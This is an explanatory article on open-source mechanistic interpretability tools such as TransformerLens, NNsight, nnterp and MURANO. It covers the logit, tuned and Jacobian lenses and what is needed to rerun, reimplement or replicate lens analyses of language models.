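# Open-source tools for mechanistic interpretability and the reproducibility of lens analyses

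## What is a lens, and what must a researcher have to use one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks through their internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural study, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs. As a language model runs, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret directly. A lens is any map from an activation to scores over the model's vocabulary. Researchers can rank words by these scores to see at which layer an answer first appears, or which word ranked in its place a few layers earlier.

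The software for this is public, and a basic lens takes a dozen lines of code. Reproducing its word list can be harder, especially for a single attention head, one of the many units that run in parallel in each layer. Attention Lens, a 2023 tool, trains a separate decoder for every head, so anyone checking one of its readings needs the trained decoders as well as the model.

### One token through a transformer

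Nearly all current language models are transformers. GPT2-medium, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer with 24 layers. Its tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. An embedding table supplies a vector of 1,024 numbers for each token, and the model adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

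Each layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its feed-forward block. Barez and colleagues write the update at layer ℓ as

`h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))`

`h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)`

and leave out, for simplicity, the normalisation that modern models apply before each block. Since every step is an addition, the residual stream at any layer equals the embedding plus everything that the blocks below have written.

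Attention is the only place where information passes between positions. GPT2-medium has 16 heads in each layer, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic of one of them. For the current position the head computes a weight for every position up to and including it, by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each of the others. It multiplies the residual stream at each position by a value matrix, which in GPT2-medium shrinks 1,024 numbers to 64, and adds up the results according to the weights. That 64-number sum is the head's output before the output projection. The head's own slice of the output projection, the matrix W_O, then expands it to 1,024 numbers, which is the head's output after the output projection and the form in which it enters the residual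 stream. (The original transformer code glues the heads' short vectors together and multiplies once by the whole of W_O. Cutting the matrix into slices, one per head, gives the same total.)

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to widen it, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix to bring the vector back to 1,024 entries.

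After the last layer, the model applies a final normalisation to the vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Llama models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the normalised vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

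### The logit lens

Those last steps need only a vector of the right length, and the residual stream has that length at every layer. In August 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, applied GPT-2's final steps to the activations of its earlier layers and called the technique the logit lens:

`p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))`

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and norm is the model's own final normalisation. The researcher trains nothing. The output is the prediction the model would make if the later layers were missing.

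Many papers, including the survey by Barez and colleagues, leave the normalisation out of the formula. Anyone who codes from this shorter version will get different numbers. Dividing a vector by its overall size only changes how peaked the probabilities are, but the learned weights and bias can also change the order of the words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, includes the normalisation and reads each layer at two points, just before the attention block and just before the feed-forward block.

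Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) give a good example of reading a prompt layer by layer in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave GPT2-medium one question with its answer (the capital of France, Paris) and a second without (the capital of Poland), then decoded the residual stream at the position where the missing answer should come. For the first several layers, neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" changes rank among the decoded words. By layer 18 "Poland" ranks first, and it still does after the attention heads of layer 19 add their output. The feed-forward block of layer 19 then adds its vector, which moves "Warsaw" into first place, where it stays for the remaining layers.

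Merullo and colleagues found similar traces in three tasks and in most of the models they tried, which ranged from 124 million to 176 billion parameters. In these traces, the subject of the question appears first and the answer afterwards. Their averages include only prompts that the models answered correctly, so they don't show what happens when a model gets the answer wrong.

The word lists alone do not show that the model uses the layer-19 vector to find a capital. To test that, they ran GPT2-medium on nonsense strings that repeat a country's name, and replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Poland prompt. The right capital rose on average from about tenth place to third, but came first in only 21.3% of cases. The vector therefore does carry something like "capital of". Decoding cannot replace this kind of intervention. Barez and colleagues call the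 logit lens correlational because a decoded word is at most information that can be recovered from the activation, and later layers may ignore or overwrite it.

### Do the middle layers use the final layer's coordinates?

Training fits W_U to final-layer vectors. A researcher who applies it to layer 12 assumes that layer 12's output uses the same coordinates, so that the direction representing "Warsaw" in the final layer also represents "Warsaw" in layer 12.

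The mathematics doesn't guarantee this. If we rotate every activation in the lower half of a working model, adjust the weights there to match, and rotate back before the upper half begins, the model's outputs stay the same, setting aside details of normalisation, but the logit lens prints gibberish for the lower half. A layer in a real transformer can only add to the residual stream, so to turn h into a rotated version Rh it would have to write (R − I)h, cancelling the old form of everything while writing the new one. This suggests that keeping the same coordinates is easier to learn, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will do so, and each model has to be checked.

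Some models fail the check. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which introduced a fitted lens (one whose map researchers train or estimate from data), reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. On one prompt in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21. The paper adds that even sensible-looking words are hard to interpret because the same feature may take different forms at different depths, which it calls representational drift.

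This finding is in slight tension with the results of Merullo and colleagues, who included the largest BLOOM model in their set. The two may be compatible, because Merullo and colleagues followed the ranks of two words chosen in advance, on prompts the model got right. That is an easier test than checking whether the top word at each layer makes sense.

*The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, limits its lens analysis to the last ten layers, where the word pieces are legible. It treats the result as a sign that information is decodable and does not claim direct causal evidence.

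When a lens's output becomes readable only in late layers, the cause is also ambiguous. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how often the lens's top three tokens at each layer included the model's final choice. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the share reached 40% in the middle layers and climbed towards 100% from layer 21 onward. For Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19 and rose steeply at layer 21. The paper takes this as support for the idea that both models form query-specific information for the next token in their deep layers. That may well be right, but the logit lens alone cannot rule out that Kimi-Audio computed its answer at layer 10 and represented it in other coordinates until layer 19, since that would produce the same curve.

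### From the residual stream to a single head

The residual stream is a running total, so a readout from it can show that "Poland" appears by layer 18 but not which components produced it. By then, about 18 layers have written to that position, each with 16 attention heads and a feed-forward block. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the logit lens gives an aggregate view, while researchers often want the contribution of one layer or head.

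Attention-level decoding reads words from one head's output instead of from the whole residual stream. In GPT2-medium, W_U can multiply the head's vector directly only after the output projection, which expands the vector from 64 entries to the 1,024 that W_U requires.

Even when the dimensions agree, the assumption behind the lens is harder to justify for a single head than for the residual stream. The residual stream must end up as a prediction, since W_U converts it to logits at the last layer. A single head's output need not resemble a prediction, because its role may be to supply information to a later head. Ferrando and colleagues describe a well-known example, the induction mechanism, by which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. An early head copies information about A into the residual stream at B's position. A head in a later layer uses that information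 to determine where to attend, and only this later head raises the score of B. There is therefore no reason to expect that decoding the early head's output with W_U will produce B. One response is Attention Lens, which fits a translator to each head instead of using W_U unchanged, as the logit lens does.

### Hooks, weights and who can get at them

Software that runs a language model normally discards each activation once the next step has used it. To keep one, a researcher needs a hook, a named point in the computation where software can read or change an activation. The researcher attaches a function to a hook, for example the one at the residual stream after layer 18. When the run reaches that point, the program passes the activation to the function, which can store it or return a different one. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the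 hooks of TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda originally developed, as a way to cache, modify, remove or replace activations during a run. Caching is enough for the logit lens, but the experiment with the borrowed Poland vector required replacing an activation.

Once hooks are in place, the researcher runs the prompt once, keeps the 24 residual-stream vectors at the position of interest, applies the final normalisation and W_U to each, and sorts each vector's 50,257 scores. This requires the activations, the weights of the final normalisation and W_U, and the tokenizer that matches scores to words.

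Researchers can get all of this from open-weight models, whose developers offer the trained weights for download, even when the training data and code stay private. An ordinary text interface doesn't provide any of it. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chat window shows a reply as one finished block, while the model computes a prediction at every input position and runs again for each new token. A programming interface that also returns the probabilities of the most likely next tokens exposes only the final layer's result.

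Only researchers with access to a closed model's internals can use a lens on it. Barez and colleagues report results from the Jacobian lens, another fitted lens, on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the decoded words were most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Researchers without that access can try the method on other models, but they cannot check these figures on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

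Even when a model's weights are open, the model may be too large for a researcher to run. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large open-weight models on shared machines, and researchers can send experiments to them remotely. PatchLens, a browser tool that Lincroft and colleagues built on NDIF, shows logit-lens readouts for models from GPT-2 up to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct without requiring users to write code. It uses the plain logit lens because any other kind would have to be fitted separately for each model. The plain lens is less faithful, and the interface displays its limits next to the readouts.

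### Rerun, reimplementation, replication

People say that they "reproduced" a lens result and mean quite different things by it. The Poland example can serve for all of them.

A rerun uses the same code on the same model. Merullo and colleagues published their code, so a reader can download it, load GPT2-medium and check whether "Warsaw" still becomes the top prediction at layer 19. A successful rerun shows that the released files are complete and still work with current software. It is only weak evidence that the analysis was right, because the rerun would repeat any bug in the code.

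A reimplementation is new code for the same analysis. The reader writes the lens from the paper's description, without using the published scripts, and applies it to GPT2-medium with the same prompts. This reveals choices that nobody wrote down, such as whether the code normalises before W_U, whether "layer 19" means before or after the feed-forward block, whether counting starts at zero, and the exact text of the prompt. Lincroft and colleagues note that a trailing space changes which token a model produces, and that the readout shows only a word fragment when an answer spans several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum".

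In a replication, researchers ask the same question about a new model or new data. For example, they might test whether the subject of the question in a prompt also comes before the answer in a Llama model, or for countries that the first study left out. A negative result doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. When Merullo and colleagues moved their own vector-transplant procedure from GPT2-medium to the larger GPT-J, it worked well for capitalizing words but much less well for capital cities and past tenses.

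## What do the public interpretability libraries make possible?

The public libraries let a researcher read or change activations in thousands of open-weight models with a few lines of Python. Most of these models come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts model weights and publishes Transformers, the library that runs them. Transformers lays out the code for each architecture differently, so a developer has to add a uniform set of hooks. The developer can either rewrite the model in a standard form that already contains hooks and load the published weights into it, or leave Hugging Face's code alone and attach hooks from outside.

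Rewriting models makes them easy for researchers to use but makes new models hard to add. Wrapping has roughly the opposite effect, although newer libraries have removed much of the inconvenience for researchers.

### Rewriting the model

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022. He writes in its documentation that he had left Anthropic's interpretability team to try independent research, and found good open software for training and using models but very little for examining their internals. Versions 1 and 2 contain one general-purpose transformer, `HookedTransformer`. When a user asks for GPT-2, the library rearranges the published weights to fit `HookedTransformer` and runs it instead of the original code. It converts Llama models the same way, so their hooks have the same names, and a script for one model needs few changes for another.

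Adding an architecture to `HookedTransformer` requires reproducing its whole computation there. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls this the biggest pain point of the library's first two versions. Support for new models lagged behind the field, and any difference from Hugging Face's version could hide a bug. Tools that depend on TransformerLens had the same gaps in model support. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser interface that uses TransformerLens to capture activations. To use it with a model that TransformerLens doesn't support, users must write the connecting code.

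Checking a rewritten model also takes work. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer wanted everyone who contributed a new model to submit logits showing that it agreed with the Hugging Face version, and he planned a small tool to calculate them. Automated tests already covered the smallest model in each family, but the smallest LLaMA had 7 billion parameters, too many for a routine test. His best idea was to test a miniature LLaMA with random weights. This can show that the code loads and runs consistently, but not that the full-sized model gives the right answers.

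Even a correct rewrite may do the arithmetic in a different order and round differently. The differences usually matter little, but mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive because they send each token to only a few of several feed-forward blocks, and a tiny difference can change which blocks are selected. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the logit errors for Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. An error of that size would leave a clear favourite at the top of a word list, but it could swap two words that are nearly tied.

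### Wrapping the original

NNsight keeps the original Hugging Face model and adds a tracing system. Inside a tracing block, the researcher specifies which activations to save or replace, and NNsight does so while the model's original code runs. According to *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), this preserves the model's exact behaviour and works for any architecture that Hugging Face provides. NNsight's developers therefore don't have to rewrite each new architecture.

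The researcher has more work to do because module names differ between architectures. GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h`, for example, and Llama's are at `model.model.layers`. Hugging Face can also change what a layer returns from one release to the next, and these changes have caused silent bugs in interpretability code.

Dumas wrote nnterp to deal with the naming. It is a thin layer on top of NNsight that gives the parts of every supported model the same names: `embed_tokens`, `layers`, a `self_attn` and an `mlp` in each layer, `ln_final` and `lm_head`. If nnterp doesn't recognise a model's names, the user supplies a short list matching them to the standard ones. Attention weights take more effort, since Hugging Face's code computes them in the middle of a function. To support them in a new architecture, the user has to find the variable that holds them, and nnterp's access can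 break if Hugging Face renames that variable.

TransformerLens itself moved to wrapping with version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026. Its new loader, TransformerBridge, runs the Hugging Face model and presents it through TransformerLens's familiar hooks. Each architecture needs an adapter, a Python class whose contents the developers set out in TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*. It contains

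- settings that describe the model, such as whether it uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm;
- a map from TransformerLens's names to Hugging Face's, for example from `blocks` to `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and to `model.layers` in Llama;
- rules for reshaping weights, including one that splits GPT-2's combined query, key and value matrix.

The contributor then registers the adapter in two files, loads a small model, and checks that the hook names and weight shapes are correct. A verification suite compares the model's outputs with Hugging Face's.

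Writing an adapter takes far less work than rewriting a transformer, and some of that work no longer needs a person. Larson planned a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft adapters. Commit messages in a mirrored copy of the TransformerLens code repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, list Claude as co-author of at least ten adapters by about September 2026.

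Wrapping preserves the model's own computation, but the hooks can still record the wrong values. For Gemma models, Hugging Face's code multiplies the token embeddings by a constant inside the embedding step. If an adapter author adds the same scaling at the hook, the recorded values will include it twice. Some architectures also lack an exact counterpart to an old hook. OLMo 2 normalises after the attention block instead of before it, so several hooks for the inputs of attention and feed-forward blocks read the residual stream at a later point than they do in GPT-2.

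A wrapper still requires some rewriting. For some architectures, the bridge recomputes the intermediate steps of attention in order to expose them. The mirrored commit messages describe an error in that code for models with DeepSeek-style attention. The code read a position-encoding setting but never applied it, and on affected models the recomputed attention was off by up to about 0.005. Checking only the final logits can miss errors in code used only for the hooks, so researchers who study single heads also need tests of those heads.

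### One logit lens in three libraries

Suppose a researcher wants to repeat the Poland example and see what GPT2-medium's residual stream decodes to after 18 layers. In TransformerLens 3.0 the code begins like this:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2-medium")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(prompt)
h = cache["blocks.18.hook_in"]
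```

The library counts blocks from zero, so the input to block 18 is the residual stream after the first 18 layers. The researcher applies the logit lens to `h` using the bridge's `ln_final` and `unembed`. A loop over the blocks gives the whole trace. Besides choosing the model and the prompt, the researcher has to decide whether to include the second line, which restores the weight processing that older versions applied by default. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends it for logit-lens work.

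With NNsight, the researcher opens a tracing block and saves the output of `transformer.h[17]`, the eighteenth layer. The researcher has to know GPT-2's internal names and whether the layer returns a plain tensor (an array of numbers) or a tuple with the tensor inside. The final normalisation and unembedding also keep their Hugging Face names, `transformer.ln_f` and `lm_head`. To run the analysis on Llama, the researcher has to change the paths to the layers and the final normalisation.

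nnterp needs the least code. The researcher loads `StandardizedTransformer` with the model's name and calls the built-in logit lens. Anyone who wants the vector itself can read `layers_output[17]`, which is always a plain tensor, and the same line works for Llama.

nnterp can also track words that the researcher picks in advance, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland". It follows only the first token of each word, with and without a leading space. For "Lyon", one example in Dumas's paper, the tracked tokens could be "Lyo" with a space and "Ly" without one. The second is also the start of "Lyric", so its probability may have nothing to do with the city. Researchers should look at the tracked tokens before reading anything into the curve.

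TransformerLens is more convenient than nnterp for studying a single attention head. In compatibility mode, it provides each head's output before the output projection as a separate vector (for GPT2-medium, 16 vectors of 64 numbers at each position), along with each head's slice of W_O. nnterp's standard interface covers only the input and output of the whole attention block, and that output already sums the heads' contributions. Dumas lists access to the key, query and value activations as future work. To isolate a head, an nnterp user can use NNsight directly, take the 1,024 numbers that enter GPT2-medium's output projection, and split them into 16 pieces. This isn't difficult, but the user has to know the layout, and a mistake would produce a word list for the wrong numbers.

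### What "supported" means

Some projects count architectures, meaning designs such as GPT-2 or Llama, while others count individual published models. One architecture may have hundreds of these.

| Software | Stated coverage | Stated by | Date of statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransformerLens 2.0 | roughly two dozen model families | Larson | April 2026, looking back |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | 48 architectures, 9,000 models | Larson | April 2026 |
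| TransformerLens 3, later | over 50 architecture families, over 9,000 models | TransformerLens | June 2026 |
| NNsight | any architecture that Hugging Face provides | Dumas | 2025 |
| nnterp | over 50 model variants; 16 families in one passage, 21 in another | Dumas | 2025 |

The jump from two dozen families to 9,000 models is smaller than it looks because the first figure counts families and the second counts individual models. Bryce Meyer, who maintained TransformerLens before Larson, compared model counts on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects publicly. He put version 2 at 200 models and the beta of version 3 at almost 5,000, and he called the second figure hypothetical support. An adapter covers every model with the matching architecture, including models that nobody has tried.

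TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* therefore lists each model with a status, a verification date, and a score for the quality of its generated text, which the project tests only in English. The mirrored commit messages show that a large model can enter this list without a full test. For one Qwen architecture, the contributor verified a tiny test model and registered the real 35-billion-parameter models as unverified until someone with bigger hardware could run them. A researcher should look up the exact model before relying on the headline number.

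nnterp also tests each model on the user's own machine. Whenever a user loads a model, it runs four checks.

1. The outputs of the model's parts must have the expected shapes. This can catch a renaming that points to the wrong part.
2. Attention weights must sum to 1. The check applies only if the user has switched on access to them, which requires a slower implementation of attention.
3. A change to an activation must change the model's output. If it doesn't, the code may be editing a copy that the model never uses.
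4. Skipping a layer must preserve causality. Dumas doesn't spell this out, but it presumably means that a position still can't depend on later ones.

These checks take little effort, and the first kind of failure is common enough to justify them, but they can't establish that a readout is right. For example, GPT2-medium's attention and feed-forward blocks both output 1,024 numbers at each position, so if someone swapped their names, the shapes would still match and edits would still affect the output. Dumas therefore calls these tests sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may remain.

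### From a single readout to an experiment

Experiments like the Poland vector transplant take more code than a logit lens, and other releases are designed to make them easier to write and share.

One of them is pyvene, a 2024 library that lets users declare an intervention instead of programming it. In the Poland case, the user would specify the layers, the component and the positions to change, and the library would carry out the replacement. A declared intervention is easier to inspect than a page of hook functions because the choices that affect the result are in one place.

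*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole analysis. The tool, released in August 2026, divides an experiment into steps, and each step declares which named results it reads and writes. For a logit lens, `LoadPrompts` stores the prompts under the name `prompts`. `LogitLens` reads them, runs the lens at each chosen layer, and stores the scores as `logit_lens`. If a researcher puts the steps in the wrong order, MURANO detects that `prompts` is missing and stops before running the lens.

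MURANO gives the parts of a model standard addresses. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` stands for the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token position. Printing these addresses in a paper would make it less ambiguous which activations its code read. Not every MURANO operation accepts every form of address.

MURANO checks the type of a step's input but not whether the output matches the type the step declared. When it saves an experiment, it skips any result it has no file format for, usually with a warning, so a saved run may be incomplete.

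Bayat Makou and colleagues show that testing every attention head in GPT-2 small takes 17 statements in MURANO, compared with 35 in plain NNsight. They don't treat this as evidence that MURANO is easier to use or that its results are easier to reproduce. They have also used it to repeat parts of two published studies. Shorter code hides decisions from the researcher. MURANO depends on nnterp, which depends on NNsight, which runs Hugging Face's code, and a change at any of these levels can alter or break an analysis.

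The MURANO paper compares the tools in seven categories of work, using public documentation from August 2026. According to that documentation, TransformerLens directly supports recording, attribution, patching and attention analysis, while NNsight directly supports recording and patching and requires users to write their own code for the rest. Only MURANO covers all seven categories. However, its developers chose the categories, and they compared only whether each function exists, not how well it works.

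Neuronpedia is a website, so visitors don't need to install anything. It specialises in features, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that breaks an activation into many parts. Visitors can look up a feature and steer the model with it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no support for activation patching on the site, so an experiment like the Poland transplant needs another tool.

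### Larger models and users who don't program

Researchers can use NNsight with NDIF to study models too large to run locally. A tracing block can describe an experiment before anything runs, so NNsight can send the description to NDIF, where the model is already loaded. The researcher depends on NDIF to keep serving that model, and a reader who wants to rerun the analysis later will need either NDIF or enough hardware to run the model without it.

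PatchLens replaces the code with a grid of logit-lens readouts, with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. Users can click a cell to see its ranked words, or drag it onto another prompt's grid at the same layer to replace the activation there. In one example, Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then completed the Colosseum prompt with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

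Before building PatchLens, its developers watched 13 philosophy graduate students use a logit-lens notebook. One student wrote a prompt with the pairs "man: woman", "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Nine of the ten students who finished found something potentially interesting in this way, but they had difficulty designing an experiment that would show whether it held more generally.

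Lincroft and colleagues then tested the finished tool with 61 people with no formal AI background. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, an interactive website that uses GPT-2 to teach how a transformer works, and gave everyone the same 13 questions afterwards.

The PatchLens group answered 7.44 questions correctly on average, and the other group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so the study doesn't show which tool teaches better, but it rules out a sizeable advantage for PatchLens on this test. The questions covered only material that either tool could teach, so they didn't measure whether people had learned to interpret a lens or an intervention, which is what PatchLens adds.

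The groups differed much more in behaviour than in scores. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. Part of this gap comes from the tools' design, because Transformer Explainer opens with a worked example, while PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt. PatchLens users reported slightly lower mental demand, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. They complained more often about navigating the interface, while the other group complained more about jargon.

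A browser tool can get newcomers to try their own prompts on a large model. By design, it patches one position in one layer for one pair of prompts, so checking whether a result holds across many prompts still requires code.

### Who maintains the software, and what happens to old notebooks

Several of these tools depend on very few people. After Nanda stepped away from TransformerLens, Joseph Bloom, listed as co-author in the project's citation, asked Meyer, a software engineer, to become primary maintainer. Meyer took on the role shortly before version 2.0, at first part-time. Larson, also a software engineer, took over in February 2026 when Meyer needed to step back. One commenter on Manifund counted more than 500 public code repositories that used TransformerLens, including some from Meta and the AI safety organisations Redwood Research and METR.

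The funding was small and short-term for software with so many users. In 2025 Meyer asked on Manifund for $10,000 to work on TransformerBridge for two months, plus $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have let him manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda paid for the two months and disclosed that he had created the library and that his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year. Larson's announcement of version 3.0 doesn't name a funder.

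Other projects come from academia. Dumas, the sole author of the nnterp paper, was at the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay and the research training programme MATS. MURANO comes from a laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, with funding from the German federal government, the state of Hesse and the German Research Foundation. A grant can pay for a first release, but users need somebody to repair the software each time Hugging Face changes its code.

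Whether an old TransformerLens notebook still runs depends on when its author wrote it. During version 1, the developers sometimes renamed parts of the interface without warning. When Meyer took over, he found several such changes but didn't know their full extent, and he warned that code written for version 1.0 might fail even on 1.17. Since 2.0, the project has promised to remove features only in new major versions.

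A notebook written for TransformerLens version 2 should mostly run on version 3, because `HookedTransformer` is still there. Version 3.0 removed one function and one parameter that were already deprecated by version 2.0. `HookedTransformer` is also deprecated, which means it still works but new code should avoid it. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* states that the next major version will remove it, while Larson describes this as an intention that the project has yet to make official.

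To move a notebook to TransformerBridge, a user changes the import and the loading line, and adds a call to compatibility mode to keep the old numbers. Scripts that load only a model's first few layers or set the context length on loading need more work because the new loader dropped those options. It also dropped the options for splitting a model across several graphics cards, but the mirrored commit messages show that developers had added multi-card loading and a loader for Jacobian lens files by about September 2026.

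The TransformerLens documentation is inconsistent about old hook names. They work on any bridge according to the migration guide, but only after the user turns on compatibility mode according to the developers' page on that mode. New code can avoid this uncertainty by using the new names, which will also matter if version 4 drops the old ones, as Larson says it may.

Recording the exact version of the interpretability library helps keep a notebook usable. With NNsight, nnterp or TransformerBridge, it also helps to record the version of Hugging Face's Transformers, because that library runs the model.

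## How do fitted lenses differ from the logit lens, and what must be released with them?

Two people who run the logit lens on the same weights, at the same layer and with the same normalisation, should get the same word list, apart from rounding. With a fitted lens, the word list also depends on which text someone used to estimate the map, how much they used, and how they averaged the results.

### The tuned lens

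The tuned lens, from 2023, has one affine map per layer, meaning a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ:

`q_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))`

For GPT2-medium, this comes to about 1.05 million fitted parameters per layer. If A_ℓ is the identity matrix and b_ℓ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

To fit the map, a researcher freezes the model and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until q_ℓ is close to p, the model's own next-token distribution at the final layer. The training objective is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q_ℓ, summed over every word v in the vocabulary:

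`KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) = Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q_ℓ(v) )`

The direction matters because the model's probabilities weight the sum, so the loss is greatest when the lens gives a low probability to a word that the model gives a high one. If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and the lens gives it 0.01, that word alone adds about 4.05 to the loss. Swapping p and q_ℓ would mainly penalise words with a high probability under the lens and a low one under the model.

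Training needs only plain text, because the model's own output is the target. It also takes fairly little compute, because each step runs the model forward but backpropagates only through W_U, the final normalisation and the affine map, not through the model's layers.

The tuned lens's objective has the drawback of rewarding prediction of the final answer. In the Poland example, a map at layer 15 would score well by outputting "Warsaw" if the activation allowed a good guess, even if the model was still working with "Poland" there. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), a study of hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, summarises this as the main criticism from the Jacobian lens's developers, who call the tuned lens's objective correlational and found that this lens tends to skip intermediate concepts.

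### From a derivative to a word list

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The lens describes an activation by how it would tend to change what the model writes, either immediately or later in the text.

Consider one prompt, and let h_(ℓ,t) be the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t. If we add a small vector δ to it, the later layers process the change, and attention carries it to later positions. The final-layer state can therefore move at every position t′ from t onward. For a small δ,

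`change in h_(L,t′) ≈ (∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)) δ`

where L is the last layer. The matrix of derivatives in brackets is a Jacobian. It has d rows and d columns, where d is the length of the residual stream, and the entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which number i of the final state changes with number j of the activation.

A transformer isn't linear, so this matrix differs from prompt to prompt and from one pair of positions to the next. According to Gurnee and colleagues, a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the particular use it is making of the concept in that context. To isolate the general part, they average over source positions, later positions and 1,000 prompts of text similar to pretraining data:

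`J_ℓ = E_(t, t′≥t, prompt)[ ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t) ]`

The result is one d × d matrix per layer. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

`lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))`

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix I gives softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)), which is the logit lens. Anyone who writes their own code can test it by making this substitution and comparing the output with the logit lens's. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* describes a reimplementation whose output was identical to the logit lens's when J was set to the identity.

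That test covers the readout but not the estimation of J. To check the estimation, the same author nudged activations in the real network and compared the effects with the computed derivatives. The largest relative error was 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. The comparison needed 64-bit numbers because GPT-2's late-layer activations are so large that 32-bit rounding erases small changes.

Even with correct code, the derivation does not fully justify the lens. A derivative describes small changes near one point, but the lens multiplies the whole activation by an average of Jacobians taken at many points. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. Suppose one context rotates a two-dimensional vector by 90 degrees clockwise and another rotates it by 90 degrees anticlockwise. Both rotations keep all the information,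 but their average sends every vector to zero. Whether J_ℓ keeps anything useful therefore has to be tested for each model and layer.

### The cost of fitting

Fitting takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt, where d is the number of entries in the final state vector. Each backward pass computes the derivative of one entry with respect to everything earlier in the network, which gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer and source position.

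For GPT2-medium, that means 1,024 backward passes per prompt, or about a million for 1,000 prompts. A model with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers needs about four million for the same number of prompts. Programs compute several rows at a time. The fitting only has to happen once per model, and reading an activation afterwards takes one extra matrix multiplication.

A laptop can fit a lens for a small model, but slowly. The Hugging Face collection *jspace-lenses* contains a lens for the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. The collection's author fitted this lens overnight on an Apple M4 laptop using 40 prompts, at about nine minutes each. At that speed, 1,000 prompts would take more than six days.

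### Changing the backward pass and the average

Researchers soon modified the J-lens. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) includes a family tree of the logit lens's descendants. The J++-lens is a useful one to examine in detail because it has the same form as a J-lens, one matrix per layer, but estimating it requires considerably more than a text corpus.

Its backward pass comes from *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers*. Ordinary derivatives can be a poor measure of an activation's total contribution. For example, doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the derivative of normalisation in the direction of the vector is zero, even though the next block depends on that vector. The R-lens removes this problem by treating the divisor in the normalisation as a constant.

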